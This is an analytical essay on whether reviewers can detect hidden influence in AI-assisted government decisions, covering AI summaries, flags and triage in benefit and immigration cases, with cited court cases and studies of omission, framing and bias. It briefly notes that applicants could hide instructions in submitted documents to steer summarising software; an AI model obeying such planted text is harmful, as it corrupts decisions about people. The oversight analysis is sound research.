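# Can reviewing an AI-assisted decision's stated reasons catch influence hidden in machine-assembled inputs?

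## What does a reviewer of an AI-assisted decision get to see?

Public authorities increasingly use software to prepare the material that officials use to decide visa applications, benefit claims and asylum cases. The software may summarise the papers, order the cases or attach a warning to a case. An official then makes the decision and writes down the reasons, and anyone contesting the decision starts with those reasons.

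Canada refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, who objected that AI had shaped the refusal. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the judge agreed that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" but held that the court's task was still to look at the record and the decision. If the software had left something out before the officer began to read, could anyone tell from the record and the decision?

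In an invented example, an official must decide a claim for disability benefit. The 80-page file contains the claimant's form, several years of a family doctor's notes, a physiotherapist's reports and, on pages 61 and 62, a rheumatologist's letter explaining that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. An AI model condenses the file into a two-page summary and leaves out the letter. The official reads the summary and refuses the claim. In the stated reasons, the official cites the doctor's note of a normal gait and the physiotherapist's report of steady improvement, and concludes that the evidence does not establish a lasting limit on the claimant's ability to work. The cited documents are real, and the conclusion follows from them.

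### From the file to the reasons

The *source record* is everything that people submitted or collected in a case, before any software condensed or sorted it. Eighty pages is short for a US disability claim, where one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). The report cites one study's estimate that half of the evidence repeats reports from earlier visits, so an agency has a good reason to want a shorter version. The source record is already incomplete before it is shortened. For example, a claimant without health insurance may never have seen a specialist, in which case the record contains no specialist's letter.

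The software turns this record into the *machine-assembled input*, the summary, table, ranking, flag or search result that the decision maker receives. This input leaves out whatever the program doesn't select, often including the context of what it does select. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a program that used fixed search rules to pull blood-pressure readings and medications from treatment records and list them on a summary sheet for the officials who rate disability claims. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) reports that some sheets did not show whether a reading came from, for example, an emergency-room visit. Claimants may not know what the software kept. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that asylum seekers in the UK may correct the record of their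 interview but may not see the AI summary that the decision maker reads.

The decision maker may be an official, a judge or an AI model. At this stage, it is mostly their working that gets lost. Haghshenas's complaint concerned a program called Chinook, which Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Processing aids* describes as an Excel-based tool that gathers an applicant's details from the department's main case system onto one screen. Officers prepare the decision there, with their reasons if they refuse, and both then go into the main system, but their working notes do not. McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook*, a law firm's account, says those notes disappear when the officer closes the spreadsheet. The department maintains that Chinook uses no AI, though the screen displays notes from other automated tools. For a reviewer, whether Chinook counts as AI matters less than the fact that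 the officer was reading a screen put together by software. An AI model that decides a case may write a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text before its answer, and whoever runs the system may keep that text or throw it away.

Decision makers can go back to the source record, but they may not because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow machine output, or to miss what it leaves out, without adequate checking. The veterans' summary sheets carried a disclaimer instructing officials to check other sources by hand, but officials told the inspectors there was still a risk of deciding from the sheet alone.

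The last item is the *stated reasons*, the explanation that a person or an AI model wrote for the decision. These are also a selection. The officer who refused Haghshenas noted a low salary estimate for an engineer, revenue forecasts without clients to support them, no budget for a warehouse and no proof of licensing, but did not mention Chinook in the notes.

Reasons are *faithful* when they report the factors that produced the decision. An *unverbalised influence* is a factor that measurably changes decisions but that the reasons do not cite. A *post hoc rationalisation* is a set of reasons that someone composes after making a choice, and that justifies the choice without describing what caused it. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, describes courts' marked resistance to one form of rationalisation, the new reasons that an authority offers after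 someone has challenged its decision. A rationalisation that the official writes on the day of the decision does not trigger this resistance.

The official in the benefit case may have given an honest and complete account of what they weighed, without rationalising anything. The claimant may still have lost the benefit because of the missing letter.

### Four levels of review

A reviewer may be a supervisor, a quality checker, an auditor, a tribunal or a court. What each can find out depends first on which documents they have.

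| The reviewer holds | What the reviewer can check | In the invented benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons alone | Whether they are coherent and adequate (*reasons review*) | The refusal reads well |
| The reasons and the machine-assembled input | Whether the reasons fit what the decision maker received (*record review*) | They fit, since the letter appears in neither |
| The reasons and the source record | Whether the reasons fit the case file (also *record review*) | The letter turns up on page 61, with no sign of why the official passed over it |
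| All three, with logs of how the software ran | Whether the input fits the source record (*source comparison*), and how the software produced it | The letter is in the file and missing from the summary, and the logs may explain how |

"Record review" is an ambiguous term, because "the record" may or may not include the machine-assembled input. A reviewer who has the whole file but not the summary may find the rheumatologist's letter, but cannot tell whether the official never saw it or read it and found it unpersuasive. If the reasons don't mention the letter, that doesn't settle the question, at least in Canada, where visa officers need not mention every document and the court in Haghshenas's case deemed the officer to have considered all the evidence.

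Refused applicants usually start near the top of the table. CIC News (2025) reports that Canada's immigration department sends the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter, sometimes with portions removed, and that applicants must file an access request for the fuller notes in the case system. US veterans and their families are entitled to more. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), a decision notice must summarise the evidence considered, identify findings in the claimant's favour and explain how to obtain the evidence. These details help only if they are right. The inspectors examined a system that can grant survivors' benefits and write the letter with no human involved. They estimated that at least 8,000 of some 8,100 automated decisions had a legal or procedural deficiency in the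 decision or the letter, including incomplete evidence summaries. The available evidence did support the grant for most of these claims, so poor reasons accompanied sound outcomes, the reverse of the invented refusal.

Courts see more than applicants do, but they may not see everything the authority used. In *judicial review*, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful and does not decide the case afresh. Sales explains that in England the court normally works from written evidence and does not order the authority to hand over its documents. It relies on the authority's "duty of candour" to explain all the relevant facts. An authority that regards a summary as a mere convenience may not consider it a relevant fact, and so may not mention it.

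Internal quality checks can also miss problems in how a case file was assembled. The US Social Security Administration reviews the disability benefits that state offices award and generally finds high accuracy, but the National Academy of Social Insurance points out that the reviewers work from the file the state adjudicator assembled, and that nobody knows whether bias affects the assembling. People assemble that file, but a reviewer who sees only a machine-made summary, without the underlying evidence, is in the same position. The agency also has a tool called IMAGEN that organises medical evidence for some of the state examiners, and another, Insight, that checks judges' draft decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies at the hearings stage. The Social Security Administration (2024) describes Insight as analysing the free text of decisions together with other case data. Such a tool can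 catch a draft that contradicts itself, but not the absence of a medical report that never reached the judge, because that absence creates no contradiction.

Outsiders rarely get to see the input, the source record and the decision together, but they could with the veterans' summary sheets because the department uploaded each sheet to the veteran's electronic claims folder. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) describes Chinook as storing no data, as a privacy measure, so the screen an officer read may not survive for review. The inspectors of the veterans' sheets found 11 of 30 deficient in a first sample and 17 of 30 in a second. One case resembles the invented one, except that the error favoured the claimant. The sheet listed two blood-pressure readings, one of them high enough for a bigger award, but omitted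 a third from the same day that was in the treatment records and was not high enough. The official raised the award, apparently relying on the two listed readings alone, although the full evidence did not support the increase.

Reviewers who have the documents can still miss faults in them. The department's own check had reported 100% accuracy for sheets in which the inspectors found faults, and a contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined. The department's leaders could not explain the discrepancy, though one suggested that the staff who did the check lacked expertise in automation. So the table shows the most that a reviewer at each level could find, and many will find less.

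Unlike the documents, logs show which pages the software read, under what instructions, and perhaps whether the official ever opened the full file. Sales lists a good audit trail, which programmers can build in, among the attractions of automated systems. Logs and a saved input also make it easier to run a *counterfactual test*, in which someone decides the same case again with one feature changed (the letter put back, for instance) to see whether the outcome changes.

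### How the input can mislead

The plainest distortion is a statement in the input that nothing in the source record supports. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on language models in policing, gives the example of a generated witness statement containing the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", when the witness had not described the woman at all. Older software has produced similar errors by misreading records. One veteran's summary sheet presented oxygen levels as blood-pressure readings and dated a reading to 1902, decades before he was born.

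Omission is harder to define. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission has to mean leaving out something that matters, and people disagree about what matters. *CARE* (2026) tests a method for catching both inventions and omissions in medical summaries, and scores it against the judgements of individual clinicians. On short notes of medical visits, the omission score was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, because the two agreed less about which omissions were important. The sample was only 15 or 16 documents for each type of record, but the result suggests that deciding whether a summary left out anything important is partly a judgement about the case, which the official is supposed to make. *OmitEHR* (2026) bases its standard of importance on what clinicians chose to include in thousands of past hospital summaries. That is sensible, though such a standard could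 carry over their habits of leaving things out.

A summary can also mislead through framing and order, even if it reports every fact accurately. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that a summary may preserve each quoted fact yet add a relationship between them that changes whom readers blame. If the benefit summary had mentioned the rheumatologist's letter, but only after a paragraph on the claimant's "steady improvement", the official might have thought the letter was out of date. In the experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants who read AI summaries on four public debates reported attitudes closer to the summary's stance than people who saw no summary. Misleading framing may also be hard to detect. When *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) had several AI models check summaries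 of conversations for specific kinds of error, all of them struggled to spot a changed meaning.

Flags direct an official's attention to some parts of a file over others without changing the documents. Chinook can highlight favourable considerations by keyword, according to the law firm BCF (2024), and it shows officers indicators chosen by the immigration department. Even an accurate flag can lead an official to read one page closely and skim the other 79.

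In *triage*, software sorts cases by priority, risk or route before anyone decides them. BCF describes separate Canadian systems that grade applications by complexity before an officer takes them up. Sales mentions a Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, which significantly affected their outcomes. He also suggests that where the law gives an official discretion, AI may have to remain an aid, such as a triage system that raises "red flags" for a person to examine. That is a sensible limit on delegation, but it puts the software's influence where a single case file is least likely to reveal it. If a program had sent the invented claim to a queue where officials spend ten minutes on each file, the reasons would cover gait and physiotherapy exactly as before. Even a reviewer with every document in the case would need other cases for comparison. Sales similarly notes that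 bias in opaque systems may be very difficult to detect until they have produced enough decisions for patterns to emerge.

Any of these distortions may be a plain error. The veterans' software missed readings partly because it could not search all of the department's record systems. Others come from tendencies that a model has learned. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries of search results favour certain sources. Someone with a stake in the outcome may also shape the input on purpose, and can do so without lying by choosing which true information the software or the decision maker sees. In each case the benefit summary would look the same, two pages with no mention of a rheumatologist. Comparing the summary with its sources would expose the gap whatever the cause. But a reviewer would need the logs, and probably many other claimants' summaries, to learn whether the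 letter was left out because of a scanning fault, a model's tendency to omit specialists' letters or someone's interference.

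## Which distortions of the input can show up in the reasons?

Suppose a second person claims the disability benefit from the invented case. Her file matches the first claimant's except that it has no rheumatologist's letter, because she never saw a rheumatologist. The software drops the letter from the first file, so it produces the same two-page summary for both. The official will probably refuse both claims on the same grounds. The second refusal may well be right and the first wrong, but a reviewer who has only the summary and the reasons sees identical papers for both claims.

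The software turns the source record S into the machine-assembled input M, so M = g(S), where g can be any transformation the software performs. R stands for the stated reasons.

1. Two different files, S and S′, produce the same input: g(S) = g(S′).
2. The decision maker works only from M. The reasons may also vary with the official's mood or, for an AI model, with random sampling, but none of that depends on which file lies behind M.
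3. So any given set of reasons is exactly as likely for S as for S′.
4. A reviewer's test takes M and R and either raises an alarm or doesn't. It must therefore raise the alarm equally often for S and for S′.

A test that catches 70% of refusals like the first claimant's will also wrongly flag 70% of refusals like the second's, because the papers are identical in both cases. A cleverer reviewer would do no better. Such pairs are not rare, since there are far more possible 80-page files than possible two-page summaries.

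A language model may write a different summary each time it runs. In that case g gives a probability for each possible summary, and M may carry some evidence about which file it came from. R adds nothing to that evidence, so P(S | M, R) = P(S | M). Once the reviewer has the input, reading the reasons should not change their estimate of what was in the file. A reviewer might well become suspicious of the input itself, such as the veteran's summary sheet with a reading from 1902. The official may mention the odd date in the reasons, but a careful reviewer could have found it from the input alone.

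### Honest reasons and bad inputs

This reasoning holds even if no one hid anything. The official could write down every thought they had while reading the summary, and the two claimants' reasons would still match. They would also match if an AI model with a perfectly faithful chain of thought decided the claims.

A different official might receive a complete and accurate summary, including the rheumatologist's letter, but refuse the claim out of distrust for people from the claimant's neighbourhood and cite the doctor's note of a normal gait. The stated reasons would then be unfaithful even though the input was sound. This refusal could be word for word the same as the one in the original case, where the reasons were faithful but the input was distorted.

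Unfaithful reasons and distorted inputs call for different checks. A counterfactual test that changed only the address in the summary might expose the prejudiced official, but it would not help the claimant with the missing letter unless someone already knew there was a letter to put back. Comparing the summary with its sources would reveal the missing letter but find nothing wrong in the prejudiced official's case. Making every official and AI model report their reasoning truthfully would therefore solve the problem of unfaithful reasons without correcting distorted inputs.

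Some authorities treat the preparation of inputs as separate from deciding. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published in February 2026 lists "triaging applications" and "creating summaries" among low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". A summary does not grant or refuse anything, but if an officer works from it, the software has determined which differences between applicants can affect the outcome. The department's classification is safe only if officers regularly go back to the file.

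### If the official also reads the file

Canada's Temporary Foreign Worker Program gives its officers an AI-generated report on each application, covering details such as the employer's address, the wage offered and any compliance problems. Under the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for this tool, officers must also examine all the relevant information independently before they decide. An officer who does this is working from S as well as M, so step 2 of the argument fails. In the benefit case, the official would find the letter on page 61 and might write that the summary had left it out.

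How far this helps depends on how often officials open the full file. Suppose they do so in one case out of five, regardless of what the summary omits. Even if they then record every discrepancy they find, a test on the summary and the reasons can flag the first claimant's file at most 20 percentage points more often than the second's. In the other four cases, officials write their reasons from the summary alone, so the original argument still applies. In most of the cases the test catches, the official will already have noticed the omission and taken the missing evidence into account.

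Authorities also buy or build these tools to save reading time. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, describes annotations that summarise basic information about each client "to reduce officer searches" in the main case system. The more searching such a tool saves, the closer the officer comes to working only from M.

### Inventions

A false statement in the input can show up in the reasons, because the decision maker may repeat it to someone who knows it is false. This seems to have happened to Kémy Adé, a health scientist who was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), Canada's immigration department refused her in February 2026 because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The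 refusal letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done any of these things or described them in her application.

In a disclaimer in the letter, the department stated that it had used generative AI to support the processing of the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. According to haroldbasset's post on the technology site Slashdot, *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the Toronto Star broke the story in March 2026 and believed this was the first refusal in which the department had explicitly referred to generative AI.

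Adé herself noticed the wrong job description. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) quotes her as "disoriented" by a description "that has nothing to do with me". (Despite its headline, the article describes her as coming from France.) Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

The source of the duties is less clear than the headlines suggest. Vukelic concluded that the AI had "hallucinated" them, or made them up. The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. Both could be right, since an officer can base a decision on a false summary. The software or a person may also have copied the duties from somebody else's file. Moving2Canada, an immigration advice site, writes that the department used a completely different occupational code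 from the one in Adé's application. If so, the duties may have come with the wrong code. Vukelic had the application and the reasons, but not the material the officer saw.

Adé could spot the error because the department's letter to her listed the false duties, and she was the one person certain to recognise them as false. If the letter had given only the conclusion, that her duties did not match her claimed experience, she would have known that something was wrong but not what. The department says an officer verified the generated content, but that officer either did not compare it with her application or missed the difference.

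Many inventions will have no such reader. If the software had credited Adé with experience that helped her, she would have received an approval and had little reason to check it for mistakes. An applicant may also not recognise a false statement about something outside their own life, such as an employer's tax history. And an invention may influence an official who never repeats it in the reasons. If the benefit summary had falsely reported that the claimant missed three medical appointments, the official might have doubted everything else the claimant wrote, then refused the claim with reasons that cited the normal gait and contained nothing false.

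Anyone can check an invented claim about a public document. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports on *Horvath v. Canada*, which the Federal Court decided on 3 November 2026. A refugee tribunal had stripped a man of his status, relying partly on a quotation attributed to an earlier Federal Court ruling that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime. The judge found that the quotation appeared nowhere in the court's rulings and sent the case back. It was "completely unclear" how the quotation had come into existence. Nobody raised AI in the proceedings, the tribunal's members are instructed not to use it for their decisions, and the man's own lawyer attributes the mistake to carelessness. The judge did not need to determine where the quotation came from, since it was wrong either way. But an authority that wanted to prevent another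 phantom quotation would need to know how this one was produced, which the tribunal's reasons could not show.

### Omissions

When the software leaves something out, the omission can decide the case without putting a false statement in the reasons for anyone to recognise. For *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 300 sections of quarterly company filings in which managers discuss results, and had an AI model condense each to about 4% of its length. Two other AI models then judged whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral, once from the full text and once from only the summary, which is the situation the argument assumes. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings. When the same models read the full text again, it changed for 7.0%, so most of the changes came from the summarising.

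The summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues took summaries that had changed a judgement and added the missing context back, without removing anything. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of procedural or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16–19%. So leaving out context, without stating anything false, was enough to change at least some of the judgements. The experiment shows that a summary can change a decision and still leave a sensible explanation available for the new one. It can't show that the judgements based on summaries were worse, because Lee and colleagues compared them with the same models' judgements based on the full text.

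A change of emphasis in the input may show up in the wording of the reasons. If the benefit summary and the official's reasons both open with the claimant's "steady improvement", a reviewer who has both documents can see where the phrase came from. But they still can't tell whether the software moved it to the top or the physiotherapist's report already opened with it.

A reviewer who has the file but not the summary can't be sure why the reasons don't mention the rheumatologist's letter, but its absence might still be evidence that the summary left it out.

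Take 1,000 cases, each with one material fact in the file, and assume that the software omits that fact from 5% of the summaries. In those 50 cases the reasons are always silent about it, because the official never saw it. In the other 950 the official did see it, but officials often don't discuss everything they read, so assume that the reasons are silent in 60% of these cases too. That makes 570. The reviewer now faces 620 silent decisions, of which 50 involve an omission:

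50 / (50 + 570) ≈ 8%

The reviewer should put the chance of an omission at 5% before reading the reasons and at about 8% after finding them silent. A tribunal that reopened every case with silent reasons would reopen 620 cases to find 50 omissions.

The result is so weak because silence is common either way. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the general rule that failing to find something is evidence only to the extent that the failure is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but it is no evidence at all if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, because there will be none whether or not a bear came. In the benefit example, silence is certain if the summary left the letter out and 60% likely if it didn't, a ratio of only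 about 1.7 to 1.

Silence would be stronger evidence of an omission if officials explained their decisions more thoroughly. If they failed to mention only 5% of the material facts they had seen, there would be about 48 silent cases without an omission and 50 with one, so silence would raise the probability of an omission to about 51%. Similarly, under a Canadian rule restated in a decision published by the Federal Court of Appeal, the more important an unmentioned document is, the more willing a court may be to infer an error from the silence. However, the official might have made that error rather than the software.

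All of this assumes the reviewer knows about the letter. Stephens points out that a person who never looks for bear tracks learns nothing from not having seen any. A reviewer without the source record is in the same position. Every set of reasons leaves out countless things, most of which were never in the file, and this reviewer can't tell which missing item matters.

### Triage

Triage can change outcomes even if every document is complete and every sentence in the reasons is true. Suppose an immigration office receives 2,000 equally strong visa applications, and its software flags half of them at random for closer scrutiny. Officers spend a few minutes on each unflagged application and refuse 15%. They spend much longer on each flagged one, notice a gap in the bank statements or an undated employer's letter, and refuse 30%.

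| | Applications | Refusal rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |

The flag has produced 150 extra refusals, each citing a real defect in a real document. A reviewer could check both the reasons and the input against the source record and find no fault in any of the 300 refusals. No one could tell which 150 were due to the flag. If closer scrutiny never turns a refusal into an approval, a refused applicant from the flagged group could claim at most an even chance of approval in the other group. Comparing the two groups reveals the doubled refusal rate, but the comparison is easy to interpret here only because the software chose the flagged group at random.

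The defects in the flagged applications were real. If the rules require a refusal for an undated letter, the officers who looked harder may have made better decisions, and the mistakes may be among the unflagged applications, some of which officers approved because they did not look closely. But officers usually have some latitude about small defects, and most long applications contain a few. If the flag follows something unrelated to the merits, the people it picks out must therefore meet a stricter standard than everyone else. The extra scrutiny is easier to defend if the flag tracks a higher risk of fraud, but the reasons in each refusal letter would look the same in either case.

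Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has a tool of roughly this kind, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. As IRCC describes it, the tool uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed an attempt to misuse the programme, and the department uses those patterns to select incoming applications for further verification. The department does not pass the tool's outputs directly to the officers who decide individual applications, and a two-step process with human involvement guards against officers refusing someone merely because of a flag. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't address the extra refusals in the example, which result entirely from the additional checking. They also hide the selection from the officer, so even an officer who wrote completely faithful reasons could not mention it.

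## How do AI summaries and triage change what reaches the decision maker?

Lee and colleagues' experiment with company filings showed that a summary can change a decision. Other researchers have measured how summaries differ from their source texts. Most worked with news interviews, court judgments, medical notes or scientific papers, so their figures are a guide to what can go wrong with a benefit claim or visa application, not an estimate of how often it does.

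### Tone and order

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted a different label as a change of framing. The framing changed in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the four models and both kinds of text. One small model, Phi-3-mini, raised the average by changing the label of 34.5% of the reviews, while the other three changed 14.5% to 16%.

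Summaries rarely reversed a text's tone completely. In the interviews, each model turned a positive text negative, or a negative one positive, in fewer than 1% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, where a small shift can change the label. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and battery, and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled the summary, which spends more of its length on the complaints, negative. The summary arguably captured the main point, since the customer was returning the tablet. The 21.86% therefore measures changes in tone, some of which may be improvements.

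To test whether order mattered, Alessa and colleagues split each original into three equal parts and measured how similar the summary was to each, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers. They counted a summary as over-weighting the opening if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third, which happened in 5.94% of cases. This measure doesn't count summaries that favour the middle, and it leaves out the last third, where the rheumatologist's letter, on page 61 of 80, would fall. A news interview may well start with its main point, but a benefit file has no such structure, since its order may only reflect when the papers arrived.

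The attempted fixes often made something else worse. Giving each third of a review an equal share of the summary helped Llama 3 8B cover the whole text better, but it also raised the percentage of summaries that over-weighted the opening from 7.0% to 15.1%.

### Summaries written for a role

An agency that buys summarising software also decides how to instruct it, and the official who reads the summary may never see the instruction. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tested how much the reader's role, as stated in the instruction, affects the summary. They used 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private-law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarised each judgment four times: for a judge, for a lawyer on each side, and with no role given.

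AI evaluators then listed the relevant facts in each judgment, labelled each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defendant (or, in private cases, the plaintiff), and checked whether each summary included it. The fact inclusion rate is the share of listed facts that the summary included. The favourability score is the inclusion rate for favourable facts minus the rate for unfavourable ones. If a judgment contains ten favourable and ten unfavourable facts, and a summary includes six of the favourable ones and four of the unfavourable ones, its favourability score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

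Summaries written for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes generally kept fewer facts than those written for judges or for no particular role, but the facts they kept hardly favoured either side. On a scale where higher scores favour the defendant, summaries for defence lawyers scored 0.012 or 0.041, depending on which AI evaluator did the labelling, and those for prosecutors scored 0.001 or 0.019. Summaries for no particular role scored slightly higher, at 0.047 or 0.048. All of these scores were smaller than their standard deviations.

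Human readers saw a much bigger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of five of the criminal cases and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. The gap is less surprising given that the defence prompt asked for arguments supporting the client and rebuttals of the other side. But it means a summary can select facts fairly evenly and still argue for one side, and a reviewer who only checked off its facts against the source would miss this.

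Some of the prompts included balancing instructions. The judge's prompt called for impartiality, and the prosecutor's called for attention to facts for and against guilt, as Swiss law requires of prosecutors. Cho and colleagues conclude that the summaries still leaned towards their roles. However, they compared different roles rather than the same role with and without the instruction, so their results can't show how much the instruction helped. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) made that comparison with collections of political tweets and product reviews, where a fair summary gives each side about the share it has in the originals. Adding "be fair with your output" to GPT-4o's prompt changed the rate of unfair summaries from 55.4% to 55.2%.

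The agency may not be the only one giving the AI instructions, since people can also hide them in the documents they submit. Schlegel raises this risk for courts in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, but as a thought exercise, not a reported case.

### Identical files about different people

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran a counterfactual test on the summarising software. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers at a London council, and made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits.

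Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in tone, topics or choice of words, but summaries by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used words about physical health about 5% more often for men. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", and the woman with "subsequent health complications".

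Both descriptions are true. Rickman searched more than 29,000 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses, so Gemma's gender gap came mainly from leaving out women's conditions. Councils allocate care by need, so a woman described more vaguely could receive less, though Rickman did not measure care decisions. A reviewer who compared the woman's summary with her file would find three diagnoses missing, but could not know that a man's summary would have included them. The gap only appears when somebody summarizes the same file with the gender switched or compares many summaries.

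Other tests found little bias of this kind. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, worked with the Dutch employment and benefits agency and varied the age, gender and background of the people in 70 short requests, for example for a loan or a visa. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarised the requests, the researchers masked any words that identified the person's group, and a model then decided from the masked summary. The summaries showed minimal bias, apart from some age differences with GPT-3.5 in English. But when the same two models decided from the original requests, they favoured women, younger people and certain backgrounds. So an agency can't judge a model's summaries by its decisions, or its decisions by its summaries. The requests averaged only 120 words, though, and a longer file gives a model more to leave out.

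### Overstatement

A summary can also state a finding more broadly than the original did. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity (so that a result about some patients became one about patients in general), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these types. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of the 100 summaries did.

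| Model | Excess after a plain request | Excess after a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 points | 60 points |
| DeepSeek | 26 points | 67 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 points | 73 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 points | 4 points |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Across all the abstracts, summaries by the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the originals, so a text can be shortened without overstating it. Human experts also avoided most overstatement. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries of medical articles than in a medical journal's own summaries of the same articles.

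Some of these changes are harmless. A reader will often draw the same conclusion from "the drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain." In a benefit claim, however, the tense can matter a great deal. If a doctor notes that the claimant walked normally at an appointment in March, and the summary reads "the claimant walks normally," a single observation has become a general statement about what the claimant can do.

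A preference for broad statements may be part of the cause. In the survey reported in *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated general, unquantified scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such claims for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not.

### Have omissions fallen along with inventions?

In an early hospital test, ten doctors in San Diego gave written comments on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments by type in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* and counted 46 reports of missing information and 5 of invented or wrong information. The software ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle so little text that it sometimes read only two of a patient's notes. Later models can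 read far longer files, which removes that cause of missing information.

Better models have not always produced more complete answers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several models' answers to questions about cancer papers with those of experts. Across 75 answers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing, but they made 67 and 68 omissions, respectively, of information that the experts had included. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made two inventions or distortions but slightly fewer omissions, 64.

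Long legal files are closer to what an official faces. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, had 12 models summarise the documents from 100 US civil rights lawsuits and compared the results with experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date and the remedy sought. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the details in the experts' summaries. Of the details it gave, 66.6% matched the experts'. The other details included true ones that the experts had left out. The models did well on filing dates and badly on rare items such as settlements, which end some lawsuits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also fell by about 10% from the shortest files to the longest. When Dou and colleagues had models work through the documents in pieces, collecting checklist items as they went, they recovered 28 percentage points more of the details on average than the leading models' summaries,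 so models could find much of the information that the summaries had missed.

Tests of medical summaries in 2026 found similar gaps. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) reports omission rates of 45% to 62% in summaries of whole patient records, even with the best of the prompting methods tried. *OmitEHR* used its own software to flag ten possible omissions in each of 25 summaries of hospital stays written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The clinicians judged only those ten, so the full number may be higher.

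Many omissions do no damage. Stanford (2026) describes feedback on 100 AI summaries of hospital stays from Stanford doctors who chose to use them for their patients. The doctors noted omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget, and rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. The missing material included plans for stable long-term conditions, but also doubts about a diagnosis. The doctors could spot these omissions when they reviewed the summaries. A benefits official who has never met the claimant or opened the file is much less likely to notice that a doctor's doubts are missing, and the claim may depend on them.

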